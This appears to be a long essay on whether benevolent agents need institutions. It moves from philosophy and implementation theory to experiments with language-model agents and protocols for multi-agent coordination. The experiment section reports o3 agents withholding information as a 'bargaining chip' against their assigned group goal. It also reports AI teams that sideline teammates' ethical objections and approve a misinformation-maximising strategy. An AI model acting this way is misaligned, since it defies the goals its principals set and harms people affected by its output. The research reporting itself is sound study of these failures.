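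Benevolence alone supports such restraint up to a point. In the dispute over the land, an angel who refuses a compromise gains 1 immediately. If the other angel then refuses to compromise with it, it loses 2 in each later dispute. If there is always a 90% chance of another dispute, it can expect nine more, so it loses 18 to gain 1. But if one dispute has thirty times the usual stakes, perhaps because lives depend on it, refusing to compromise gains 30 and still loses only 18. If nobody would find out, it loses nothing. Good people therefore have reason to accept most rulings they dislike, but less reason to accept the ones they think gravely harmful.

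A separate duty to obey could fill this gap if it had enough weight. A duty that counted for 20 units would settle the ordinary dispute over the land, but it would not stop the nurse, who thinks 50 are at stake. An absolute duty would stop her, and people who all had one would obey without being forced. But that duty doesn't follow from wanting what is best for everyone, and it would require them to carry out a fair ruling even if it was disastrous. The nurse may not think the lottery is fair, because it gives no weight to the girl's extra years.

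Brennan and Freiman's position is therefore convincing when applied to people whose goodness includes a very firm respect for agreed procedures. Kavka's angels may lack this respect, and so may impartial agents who judge every act by its results. But such agents should not necessarily create a police force, because police who could stop the nurse could also stop the engineer who closes a cracked bridge against her colleagues' wishes.

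### People who do no wrong

In *Prime Justice*, Estlund (2017) asks what social institutions ought to be like if nobody did anything wrong, and he calls the answer "prime justice". People in such a society do everything morality requires, but they need not do more.

Estlund separates this question from what we should do given that people will fail to act as they should. In his example, Professor Procrastinate ought to accept a book review and write it, but since he won't write it even if he accepts, perhaps he ought to decline. The duty to decline would disappear if he did what he should, but his failure to write the review doesn't cancel his duty to accept and write it. Many familiar rules, like the duty to decline, apply only because people do wrong. For example, leaving a borrowed bicycle unlocked is wrong only because there are thieves.

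Still, Estlund thinks it is not clear that contracts, laws, police or jails would become unnecessary. He imagines two families who each need the same scarce medicine to save a member. If they have no fair way to settle the matter, each may be morally permitted to struggle for it, and keeping order might require commands backed by force. This case seems to depend on each family being permitted to put its own member first, as Maria and Tom did with their lessons. Two impartial families would want the medicine to go where it would do more good, and would happily toss a coin if it would do equal good either way.

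Estlund also thinks there may be several flawless societies. One system of property might be right with one set of moral norms, and a different system with different norms. People who would behave perfectly in any of these societies would still have to settle on the same one. This is equilibrium selection for a whole society, and Raz's legislature could make the choice without police.

### Kant on who may decide for others

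Immanuel Kant argued for the state without assuming that anyone would defy a ruling. Arthur Ripstein reconstructs the argument in *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, a chapter of his book *Force and Freedom*. Kant thought that people without public institutions could not have a proper system of rights "no matter how good and right-loving human beings might be". They would need a legislature to make rights binding, an executive to enforce them on everyone's behalf, and a judiciary to decide how they apply in a dispute. No private person can do any of this, because nobody has a duty to defer to another person's private judgement.

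Suppose a farmer fences an unowned field and plants an orchard. If the field is now his property, his neighbours have a duty to keep out even when he is away, although none of them agreed to this. Kant argues that one person's act can place a new duty on everyone else only if a public authority, acting in everyone's name, has given people the power to acquire property. It isn't enough that property benefits everyone, because people are not entitled to force others into an arrangement just because those others would benefit.

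The philosopher A. John Simmons objects that people often change each other's situations without permission, for example by buying a rare stamp that others were saving up for. Ripstein replies that the buyer gives nobody a new duty, because the others already had to leave the stamp alone when it belonged to the previous owner.

If everyone is impartial, the neighbours will keep out if the orchard does more good than grazing would, and the farmer will take down the fence if it doesn't. But the farmer still has no right that holds when his neighbours judge differently. People who think freedom requires such rights will regard this as a serious loss. *Why Even Kantian Angels Need the State*, a reply to Robert Hanna's reading of Kant as an anarchist, argues that even morally autonomous angels need the state to protect their external freedom. For people who care only about well-being, the lack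 of such a right matters only if it leads to worse results.

Kant's argument does show a limit of private arbitration, however. A private body has only the powers its members give it. If Leah and Karl appoint an arbitrator, the ruling may bind them, but it does not bind a cousin who wants Edith to live with him and never agreed to the arbitration.

### The altruism tax

Suppose the angels set up an institution. Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026) show in *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* that one kind of altruist is harder to design for than selfish people, even though altruists are trying to help.

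In implementation theory, a planner has a rule that states which outcomes are acceptable for every possible combination of people's preferences. The planner doesn't know those preferences, so she designs a procedure in which people send messages that together determine the outcome. Full implementation requires that, whatever people's preferences are, every acceptable outcome results from some equilibrium and no equilibrium leads to an unacceptable outcome.

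Savva and colleagues compare selfish people, who reach Nash equilibria, with altruists, who reach Berge equilibria. In a Berge equilibrium, each person already gets as much support as the others can give.

One of their examples works as follows, with names and colours added. Three housemates are choosing a colour for their walls.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ines** | Amber | Cream | Blue |
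| **Jon** | Amber | Blue | Cream |
| **Kay** | Blue | Cream | Amber |

The planner's rule accepts either Jon's favourite colour or Kay's, so amber and blue are both acceptable. Selfish housemates can implement this rule by having Ines name Jon or Kay and letting that person pick the colour.

No procedure implements it among Berge-style altruists. Some equilibrium has to produce blue, the colour Ines likes least. If the others could change the colour while she kept her message the same, they could make her better off, so it would not be an equilibrium. Her message in that equilibrium must therefore force blue, whatever the others send. Kay likes amber least, so her message in an equilibrium that produces amber must likewise force amber. But Ines could send her blue message while Kay sends her amber message, and the walls can't be both colours.

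Savva and colleagues prove a general theorem for cases where people may rank the outcomes in any order, without ties. If Berge-style altruists can implement a rule, and the rule never accepts an outcome when everyone prefers some other one, then the rule is dictatorial, meaning that it always picks the same person's favourite. In outline, the proof runs:

1. Suppose the rule is not dictatorial. For each person, there is then some situation in which the rule accepts an outcome that is not that person's favourite.
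2. Let each person send their equilibrium message from their own such situation. The result, call it w, can't be better for anyone than the accepted outcome in their situation. Otherwise, the others could have given that person more support.
3. Suppose a single outcome z would have been better for every person in their own situation. There is then a further situation in which everyone prefers z to w, but the mixed messages are an equilibrium that leads to w. The rule would have to accept w, although everyone prefers z. So no such z can exist.
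4. Savva and colleagues then construct a situation with circular preferences in which such a z must exist, which is a contradiction.

They present dictatorships as the only efficient rules left to these altruists. That is right for two people, where the procedure is to let Jon choose and rely on him to pick what Ines likes best. With three or more people, though, the reasoning from the housemates' case rules out dictatorships too. Suppose the rule always picks Ines's favourite. In one situation her favourite is amber and Jon likes amber least, so Jon's message must force amber. In another her favourite is blue and Kay likes blue least, so Kay's message must force blue. If Jon and Kay send these two messages together, the procedure would have to pick both amber and blue. Three or more Berge-style altruists therefore can't implement any efficient rule when people may have any preferences.

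Selfish people have more options in larger groups. Leonid Hurwicz and David Schmeidler proved in 1978 that with two selfish people, any efficient rule that a planner can implement is dictatorial. The procedure in which Ines names Jon or Kay shows that this restriction disappears with three or more. Savva and colleagues also prove that selfish people can implement every rule that Berge-style altruists can. With two people, the altruists can likewise implement every rule that selfish people can, but with three or more, selfish people can implement some rules that the altruists cannot. They call this loss of options the "altruism tax".

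The problem arises because the planner can't tell who has departed from an equilibrium. If two of three selfish people send matching reports and the third sends a different one, the planner can treat the third as the one who changed and ignore her report. In a Berge equilibrium, the planner also has to consider that the other two may have changed their reports together to help the third.

Restricting the possible preferences can remove the problem. Savva and colleagues give the example of matching people in pairs when everyone would rather have any partner than stay single. Berge-style altruists can then implement the set of stable matchings, because the procedure can respond to conflicting messages by leaving people single, which is no improvement for anyone.

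The theorem has little bearing on impartial agents. Berge-style altruists each have their own preferences, which may be entirely selfish, and they are altruistic in that they support each other's preferences. Impartial agents with the same welfare function all rank the outcomes in the same way, so a "dictatorship" in which any one of them chooses for the rest gives everyone their favourite outcome. Ada and Mo rank outcomes differently, but each acts on their own ranking, as players in a Nash equilibrium do. In a clinic with three or more such doctors, the more permissive results for Nash equilibrium would apply.

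Those results assume that somebody carries out the selected outcome after everyone has sent their messages. If the procedure selects blue, but Kay has the paint and sincerely believes blue would be bad for the whole household, the planner has the same problem as the hospital has with its nurse.

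## Experiments with language-model agents given a common goal

The agents discussed so far are assumed to be benevolent. Researchers have also run experiments with agents built from language models, which are programs trained to produce text. A researcher gives the model a role, a goal and a list of possible actions, and the model acts by writing its choice. Several copies of a model, or several different models, can work on the same task.

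Telling an agent to maximise a group's result doesn't make it benevolent. A group may do badly because its agents couldn't do the task, because they weren't trying to do what the instructions asked, or because they faced a coordination problem that would trouble even able and willing agents, like the one facing Regan's two agents with their buttons. Only the third kind of failure bears directly on benevolent agents, so an experiment is most informative when it can separate the three.

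### When helping costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an experiment designed to leave almost no coordination problem. Ten agents work for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. There are 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and each agent starts with a different set. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. A public directory lists which agent holds each piece.

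On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks as often as it likes, at no cost. It keeps a copy of anything it sends. Each finished task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it, and a new task takes its place. An agent can send a false value, in which case only the recipient pays a penalty.

Every agent is given the goal of "maximizing the system's overall revenue" and told to cooperate with the others. An agent with this goal should answer every request truthfully, whatever it expects the others to do, because an answer can only help the group. The task is therefore as easy as the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma is for impartial suspects. Sending information also leaves the sender's own revenue unchanged, so an agent has no selfish reason to withhold it.

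For comparison, Yadav and colleagues wrote a simple program that requests every missing piece, answers every request and submits each task as soon as it can. It finishes 204 tasks on average. They then ran each of eight models five times, with ten copies of the model in every run. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, finished 79% as many tasks as the program, and the worst, GPT-4.1-mini, finished 6%. OpenAI's o3 finished only 17%, while the weaker o3-mini finished 50%. Scores barely correlated with the models' positions in a public ranking of chatbots, though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

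### Unable or unwilling?

To find out why agents fell short, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system sent all the useful requests and the agents had only to answer them and submit their tasks, so a low score was supposed to indicate unwillingness to share. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully and the agents had only to ask and submit, so a low score was supposed to indicate inability. The table gives each score as a percentage of the program's total.

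| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash seems to share information readily but request it poorly. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini can do the task but withhold information.

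This is doubtful for o3-mini, which answered 95% of requests when nothing was automated. Automating the requests should have helped it, but its score fell by two thirds. It also submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it had all the pieces, down from 95%. An agent that only disliked sharing would still submit tasks that were ready, so perhaps the number of automatic requests overwhelmed it. With automated requests, GPT-5-mini also submitted a smaller share of the tasks it could have submitted, and it completed half as many in total, even though it answered a larger share of requests. The test therefore seems to measure something besides willingness to share.

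The private notes that agents wrote before acting strengthen the case against o3. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 notes for phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage. They found such phrases in 39% of o3's notes and in none of the notes by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Another planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need". But agents keep the information they send, so the second note may come from a misunderstanding of the rules. An agent that thought it would lose what it sent could withhold information even if it cared only about the group.

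### What helped

Yadav and colleagues tried three changes. The first added explicit steps to the instructions, telling agents to request what they needed, send what others requested, and submit as soon as they could. The second paid agents a $1,000 bonus for each piece they shared. The third hid from each agent the other agents' revenues, public system messages and its own earlier notes. The table shows the average number of tasks finished.

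| Model | No change | Explicit steps | Bonus for sharing | Hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |

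The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, which fits the idea that o3 could share but was not inclined to. But GPT-5-mini, which was supposed to have the same problem, gained more from the explicit steps than from the bonus. The bonus is also an imperfect test of selfishness, because if the agents counted it as company revenue, it gave even a perfectly loyal agent another reason to share.

Hiding information helped most of the weaker models, perhaps because seeing a scoreboard had led them to compete. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on average when the information was hidden, though its results varied widely between runs.

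None of the changes brought any model above 82% of the program's total. Larger groups also did worse relative to what was possible. When Yadav and colleagues doubled the number of agents to 20, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 79% to 73% of the program's total, and DeepSeek-R1 finished no more tasks than it had with ten agents.

### When agents drop each other's concerns

A team can also achieve its common goal while causing harm. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. Most of these researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

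Shen and colleagues used 12 tasks in which business success conflicts with ethics. In ten of them, a consultancy writes a proposal for a client, such as a regional bank that wants higher profits. The consultancy consists of managers, specialists and interns who email each other. Shen and colleagues based these ten tasks on cases in which US federal agencies had accused companies of breaking the law. In the other two tasks, a manager divides a programming job among several coding agents. One job is to recommend news articles that will attract as many views as possible, from a collection in which false stories tend to be more popular. The other is to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

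Another language model graded the proposals on business value and ethics. The ethics grade measured how well a proposal followed the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude. For the programming jobs, the ethics score depended on how many false stories the program recommended or how many sepsis cases it missed. The table shows how much higher or lower teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents scored than a single agent, on scales from 0 to 1.

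| Task | Business | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy proposals | +0.55 | −0.48 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 |

Single agents refused some consultancy requests, and these refusals received perfect ethics scores. But when Shen and colleagues left out the refusals, 78% of the ethics gap between single agents and teams remained. Human raters who didn't know who had written the proposals also judged the teams' work less ethical, giving it 0.38 compared with 0.72 for the single agents' work.

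The transcripts suggest two reasons. First, dividing the work hid the ethical problem. A single agent saw the whole request and always considered ethics. In a team, an agent with a broad role might raise a concern, but an agent asked only for financial projections usually didn't. Constraints that the manager left out of a sub-task tended to disappear.

Second, agents who did raise concerns had little influence. The other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. If an agent refused to take part, the willing agents carried on without it. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, since a team that works around refusals can deliver a proposal even if most of its members would have refused the request if working alone.

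Review by teammates didn't reliably help either. In one run, a coding agent designed a strategy that promoted as much misinformation as possible and asked a teammate to approve it. The teammate did so, even though it had written a more balanced method itself. Shen and colleagues suggest that each agent may assume ethics is another agent's job. They report that simple review steps did not close the gap, which changed little across 90 teams of different sizes and structures.

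The result depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 had similarly large gaps, but the two GPT models had no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when working alone, and GPT-5-mini often couldn't send emails in the right format.

The teams worked for their clients' benefit rather than everyone's, so the experiment did not test benevolent agents. But a benevolent team could miss a harm in the same way if each member considered only its own part of the work.

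### Games in which both sides want the same outcome

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in simple two-player games against copies of themselves. It turned entries in a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 stories, each with the structure of one of six games. In one story, two rival states decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. The players can't communicate, and each has its own payoffs rather than a common goal. But in three of the six games, both players like the same outcome best, or the same two outcomes equally.

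The models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61% of the stories. In "No Conflict" games, where the best choice for each player is also best for the other, they almost always succeeded. In "Coordination" games, where the players only need to choose the same option, they succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices, mostly by choosing whichever option came first. When Cobben and colleagues stated the payoffs in numbers, the models chose the same option 85% of the time, but shuffling the options lowered this by about 10 percentage points. Being first on a list is a focal point, like noon at Grand Central Station, but it only works if both players see the options in the same order.

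Of the three games, the models did worst in the Stag Hunt, at 57%. The best outcome in this game requires both players to take a risk. Suppose each gets 4 if both take the risk and 2 if both play safe. If only one takes the risk, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. A selfish player should take the risk only if the other is more than two-thirds likely to do so. For an impartial player, who weighs both players' payoffs equally, the threshold is one-sixth. Benevolence should therefore make the game much easier, but some models still often played safe. GPT-5.2 reached the best outcome 31% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 20%, compared with 85% for Gemini 3 Flash.

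Disagreement about fairness can't explain these failures. Cobben and colleagues checked three welfare functions, based on the sum of the payoffs, the lower payoff and the product of the players' gains. All three favoured the same outcomes in every game except Chicken, in which each player wants the other to back down but the worst result is when neither does.

Cobben and colleagues also added descriptions of various institutions to the stories. A trusted mediator who privately recommends an action to each player helped most, raising the success rate across all six games by 31 percentage points. Messages and contracts made outcomes worse in Chicken. When each player read that the other would back down, both often held firm, and the collision rate rose from 6% to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts. An impartial player would respond this way only if holding firm against someone who backs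 down gave a higher total payoff than both backing down.

Communication can help agents a great deal in the Stag Hunt. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that groups of agents from four different model families never coordinated without messages. Groups from a single family coordinated 52% of the time without messages and every time with them. The most useful message was the name of the action, "stag".

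### Private conventions

Copies of a model have an advantage in matching games because they tend to find the same things obvious, while agents with different histories may not. Researchers studied this problem before they had capable language models, often using Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and can give only a few hints. Agents that train with one partner can develop a private code, in which a hint about colour might mean "play your newest card". Agents that trained separately then misread each other's hints. Researchers call playing well with an unfamiliar partner "zero-shot coordination". Other-Play, a training method that Hengyuan Hu and colleagues proposed in 2020, prevents agents from relying on labels that they could swap without changing the game, such as one colour for another.

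Language models start with conventions of their own. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a small game with a shared score. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. They gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal by turning a light on or leaving it off, which doesn't affect the score, or she can remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself, which takes 5 points off the score. Either player can also end the game for a small reward.

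"On means cat" and "on means dog" are equally good codes, but the players can't agree on one beforehand. Removing the wall guarantees a payoff of 5. If Bob is going to guess, signalling with the light is better than removing the wall only if he is more than 75% likely to read the light as Alice intends.

Pairs of different models scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, recognised that neither code was better. It then decided that "on" usually means the first option, the cat, and signalled accordingly. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that "on" naturally meant "dog". Both wanted the highest shared score, but each assumed the other shared its guess about the code. Hayler and colleagues found similar failures in a small version of Hanabi, where some players assumed that a hint about a card was a request to play it, but their partners did not.

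Gemini 3 Pro used its code consistently enough to succeed with a copy of itself, but most models didn't. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was identical to it, the model removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. Instead, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob couldn't tell which one it was.

Words can also distract agents from a better option. In another game, two agents had to choose the same lever. One lever had a slightly higher payoff than the rest, and another had a big red arrow pointing to it. Either would work if both agents chose it. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one with the higher payoff.

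As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues propose a short set of written principles that developers could agree to give all their agents. Under the first version, an agent should avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention. Agents given this advice consistently removed the wall. The advice also lowered the failure rate of Grok 4.1 Fast in six of nine games and of GPT-5.2 in five. But in games where agents had time to develop a code together, it made them too cautious, and they kept taking the safe option instead.

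### Agents who reason alike

Similar reasoning is a disadvantage when agents need to do different things. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models play single-round games against copies of themselves, and told them so. Each was to maximise its own reward, but in some of the games both players gain from the same outcomes. Most models did reasonably well when both players had to choose the same action, but when they had to choose different actions, several of the smaller models came close to the worst possible score because both copies kept making the same choice.

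*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence because its agents share one task. Two copies of a model have to collect eight balls in at most ten steps. At each step, both choose a ball at the same time, without exchanging messages. In one version of the task, they collect a ball only if exactly one of them chooses it.

When the model's output had no randomness, the pair never finished. Both agents went for the most noticeable ball, collided, changed their choices in the same way and collided again. Calling one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower" didn't help, because the labels didn't specify which agent should take which ball. By contrast, two agents that each chose a remaining ball at random would finish in time in about 98% of runs.

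Randomness is not a general solution, though. In the other version, the agents collect a ball only if both choose it at once. Identical agents do well at this, but two agents choosing at random would almost never finish. Asking each agent to predict its partner's choice didn't solve the problem either. The predictions were right more than 90% of the time when the agents needed to choose the same ball, but only about 30% of the time when they needed to choose different ones.

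Yuan and colleagues instead ask each agent to work out whether a target needs one agent or both, plan how the team should divide the work, and take the part that fits its role. The Leader might start at the left end of the row and the Follower at the right. This is close to team reasoning, except that the role labels let the agents choose the same plan when several are equally good. Across all versions of the task, agents using this method had a success rate of 99.6%, compared with 71.1% for agents that predicted their partners. Yuan and colleagues designed both the method and the test, but the method also did best on two tests designed by other researchers.

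In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four agents decide in each round whether to request a unit of a limited resource, such as energy, without knowing what the others would do. If too many requested one, the system overloaded. Larger models overloaded it 72.5% of the time and smaller ones 53.8%, though the two groups also differed in other ways. If three agents shared a capacity of one and each independently made a request with probability 1/3, the system would overload 26% of the time. Mori and Johnson attribute the higher rates to agents reasoning alike about the same past rounds, so that they tend to make requests at the same time.

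That may be true, but these agents did not have a common goal. Mori and Johnson told each one to maximise its own payoff, and an agent lost a point if it held back when there was still room or when the others had exactly filled the capacity. With three agents and a capacity of one, selfish agents would be in equilibrium if each made a request half the time, independently of the others. They would overload the system in half of all rounds even if they did not reason alike. The overloads are therefore weak evidence about what agents with a shared goal would do.

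The same caution applies to *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), in which four copies of a model were told to keep their own electricity running from a shared reserve. When energy was scarce, the agents drew so much that they damaged their own later supply. Selfishness alone doesn't explain this, because calculations for the same reserve show that patient selfish users would have preserved it.

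### Do newer models coordinate better?

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2025, including all eight that Yadav and colleagues tested. Results with newer models are mixed. In the games of Sinishaw and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did well both when they had to choose the same action and when they had to choose different ones. Two identical agents with identical information can't do better than chance at choosing different actions, so these models probably used their labels, "Player 1" and "Player 2". Sinishaw and colleagues did not test them in larger groups, where most of the smaller models did much worse.

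Shen and colleagues repeated their comparison using Claude Opus 4.5. The ethics gap between teams and single agents fell from 0.48 to 0.05 for the consultancy proposals and from 0.15 to 0.01 for the sepsis task. In the news task, single agents and teams both behaved better than before, but the gap between them stayed the same.

In the game with the cat and the dog, Hayler and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer. But reasoning led some smaller models to assume a shared code that didn't exist. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Two modest models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, chose the safe option almost every time.

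## Protocols and institutions for benevolent AI agents

In these experiments, the researchers provided much of what helped the agents coordinate by adding a mediator, assigning roles or writing down shared principles. Agents from different companies will often meet without a researcher present. Unless their developers agree on some rules in advance, these agents will have to coordinate without any.

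### Is alignment enough?

An AI system is aligned, in the usual narrow sense, if it acts on the values and preferences of its principal, the person or organisation it works for. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that aligning each system separately is not enough, because agents that are safe on their own can still fail when they interact.

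They distinguish miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to reach it, from conflict, where the agents' goals differ. They count agents as having the same goal only if the agents rank all outcomes identically, as in a common-payoff game. Such agreement is rare among people, since even teammates may care who scores, but a developer can easily give many agents the same goal.

Hammond and colleagues say that aligned agents with arbitrarily similar objectives may still produce arbitrarily disastrous outcomes. This is true in theory, because Whiff and Poof could still mismatch even if they lost a million units by doing so, instead of getting 0. But that possibility doesn't show how often capable agents would mismatch. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about each other, but think greater capability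 may make conflict worse.

The report includes a small driving experiment in which Hammond and colleagues gave two GPT-3.5 models extra training, one on the American practice of moving right for an emergency vehicle and the other on the Indian practice of moving left. Together, the two models failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. GPT-3.5 is a very old model, and the training made failure likely. Still, the experiment shows that agents that each drive well in their own country can be dangerous together. A better model might detect which country it was in and follow the local rule, but someone would need to have set that rule first.

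*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) calls most AI development "solipsistic" because developers train and test a system against a world that doesn't respond to it. After release, people, organisations and other AI systems change their behaviour in response to the system. The paper argues that a system can therefore do exactly what its developers specified and still push everyone into a worse equilibrium, which may be hard to leave.

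In the paper's opening example, three competing reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure restaurant tables for their own users. The restaurants overbook in response, and tables go unused in restaurants that are officially full. Impartial systems would have no reason to make phantom bookings, because each would care about the diners it was shutting out. Most of the paper's other cases, such as pricing programs that learn to keep prices high, also depend on competing interests.

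In one case, junior radiologists learn from an AI system's annotations while senior ones lose practice at working unaided. Both groups tend to confirm the system's suggestions, and the system learns from their confirmations. Even if everyone involved wants only correct diagnoses, the radiologists gradually lose the ability to catch the system's mistakes.

### Could the agents make their own rules?

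Hammond and colleagues also give a good argument against outside rules. If agents have the same preferences and can talk, one can announce what it will do and the others can adapt. As with the two students and their exam, nobody would gain by lying. The report adds that agents might invent their own protocols, and cites an experiment in which learning agents established conventions and switched between them.

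Outside rules can also do harm, because a standard that suits today's agents could hold back better ones. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) notes that early designs often become industry norms even though they are not the best available. But a poor convention that nobody chose can last just as long, so this is also a reason not to leave everything to chance.

Trivedi and colleagues consider the objection that a capable enough system could predict how everyone else will respond. They reply that each agent would have to model the others' models of it, and would have to cut off this regress at some point. They compare this with financial markets, where a forecast can change the prices it predicts. The comparison is weak for agents with a common goal, because traders often gain by being hard to predict, while these agents want to be predictable and can say what they are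 going to do.

Before announcing plans, however, the agents need a common channel, a way to tell who is taking part, and a rule for when two of them announce different plans at once. Hammond and colleagues add that agents must recognise that there is something to coordinate and connect the same words to the same actions. The agents can't settle all of this by talking, because they need some of it before they can talk. Outside rules are most useful at this stage, and agents with a common goal can probably work out much of the rest.

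The argument for leaving agents alone is weaker if they have different welfare functions, because they would then have a reason to bluff, like Ada and Mo.

### Four aircraft and four towns

*The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal et al., 2025) describes an earthquake after which a humanitarian charity, two national governments and a commercial carrier must deliver medical aid together. An AI agent represents each party, and the agents negotiate over airspace, routes and supplies. All four parties want the aid to arrive, but they also have aims such as profit, publicity and political leverage, and each government wants to put its own citizens first.

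Suppose we remove those aims, so that each agent wants only what is best for the people the earthquake has hurt. Four agents, each built by a different developer, control one loaded aircraft each, and four towns need one load each. There are 24 equally good ways to send one aircraft to each town. If each agent picks a town at random, the chance that every town gets a load is only about 9%, and on average fewer than three towns get anything.

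A shared convention is enough here. Each agent starts with a list of the aircraft in order of registration number and a list of the towns from north to south. It finds its own place on the first list and flies to the town in the same place on the second. This sends one aircraft to each town without negotiation.

The agents could use a public random signal instead. Each morning a rescue centre broadcasts a number from 1 to 24, and each number stands for one of the possible assignments. This is better than the fixed convention if the place on the list matters, because the fixed convention might, for example, give the northernmost town the slowest aircraft every day.

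Either method fails if the agents have different lists. Suppose the fourth agent wrongly believes that the first aircraft is out of action. It then thinks it is third in line and flies to the third town. The third aircraft goes there too, so the fourth town gets nothing. The convention is also a poor guide if the plans aren't equally good, perhaps because one aircraft is too heavy for one of the runways. The agents would have to rule out the bad plans first, and they could do that separately only if they all knew about the runway.

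The convention is self-enforcing because, if the others follow it, an agent that flies elsewhere sends a second load to one town and leaves another without any. The body that sets the convention therefore only has to make sure every agent knows it, and needs no power to punish. This body could be a relief agency, a standards organisation, or a single developer if other developers copied it. Hammond and colleagues expect companies to supply some shared infrastructure of this kind, because communication protocols make their agents more useful and bring in revenue, but too little of other kinds, such as tools for reporting incidents.

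### Orders that arrive twice

On the second day the agents need to send each other requests, and the damaged network loses some of them. A message standard with acknowledgements could work like this:

1. The sender gives each request a unique number and states what it wants, where and by when.
2. The receiver acknowledges the request by repeating its number.
3. If no acknowledgement comes, the sender sends the request again with the same number.
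4. The receiver acts on each number only once, however many copies arrive.
5. If the sender has heard nothing by a set time, it follows a fallback plan that both agents already know.

If all goes well, both agents end up with the same record of who has promised what. The number in the fourth step prevents duplicate orders. Suppose the charity's agent asks the carrier's agent for 500 blankets. The request arrives but the acknowledgement gets lost, so the charity's agent asks again. Without the number, the carrier's agent would send 1,000 blankets. If the network lost one acknowledgement in ten, the carrier's agent would duplicate about a tenth of all orders. The fifth step is needed because, as with the two generals, the agents can't reach common knowledge however many acknowledgements they exchange.

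An acknowledgement also shows only that a message arrived. Suppose an agent for one of the governments asks the charity for 200 water kits, meaning kits that supply one person for a day, but each of the charity's kits supplies a family of five. Both agents record an order for 200 kits, and five times as much water arrives as the government wanted, perhaps leaving another town short. It would be safer for the receiver to restate the request in different words, such as "water for 1,000 people for one day", so that the sender can correct any mistake.

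A messaging standard is self-enforcing among agents with a common goal, because a message that others can't read does no good. Engineers and companies can set such standards, as they already do.

### What current standards specify

*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) compared five standards for connecting agents. It looked for six things a group of agents would need to make decisions together: rules for membership, structured debate, voting, a record of dissent, a way to refer decisions to a human, and a reliable log of how the group decided. It found no full support for any of the six, and partial support for only three.

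| Standard | Main use | Partial support for |
|---|---|---|
| **MCP** | Connecting an agent to tools and data | Log |
| **A2A** | Finding other agents and handing tasks to them | Membership |
| **ACP** | Exchanging structured messages | Membership, debate |
| **ANP** | Routing messages between agents | None |
| **ERC-8004** | Recording agents' identities and reputations | Membership, log |

With A2A, which Google developed, an agent publishes a card describing what it can do, and other agents can then send it messages and tasks. ACP comes closest to structured debate, because its agents can make, accept, reject and counter proposals. But Kang and Diponegoro regard this as bargaining between two parties, not a way for a group to reason together.

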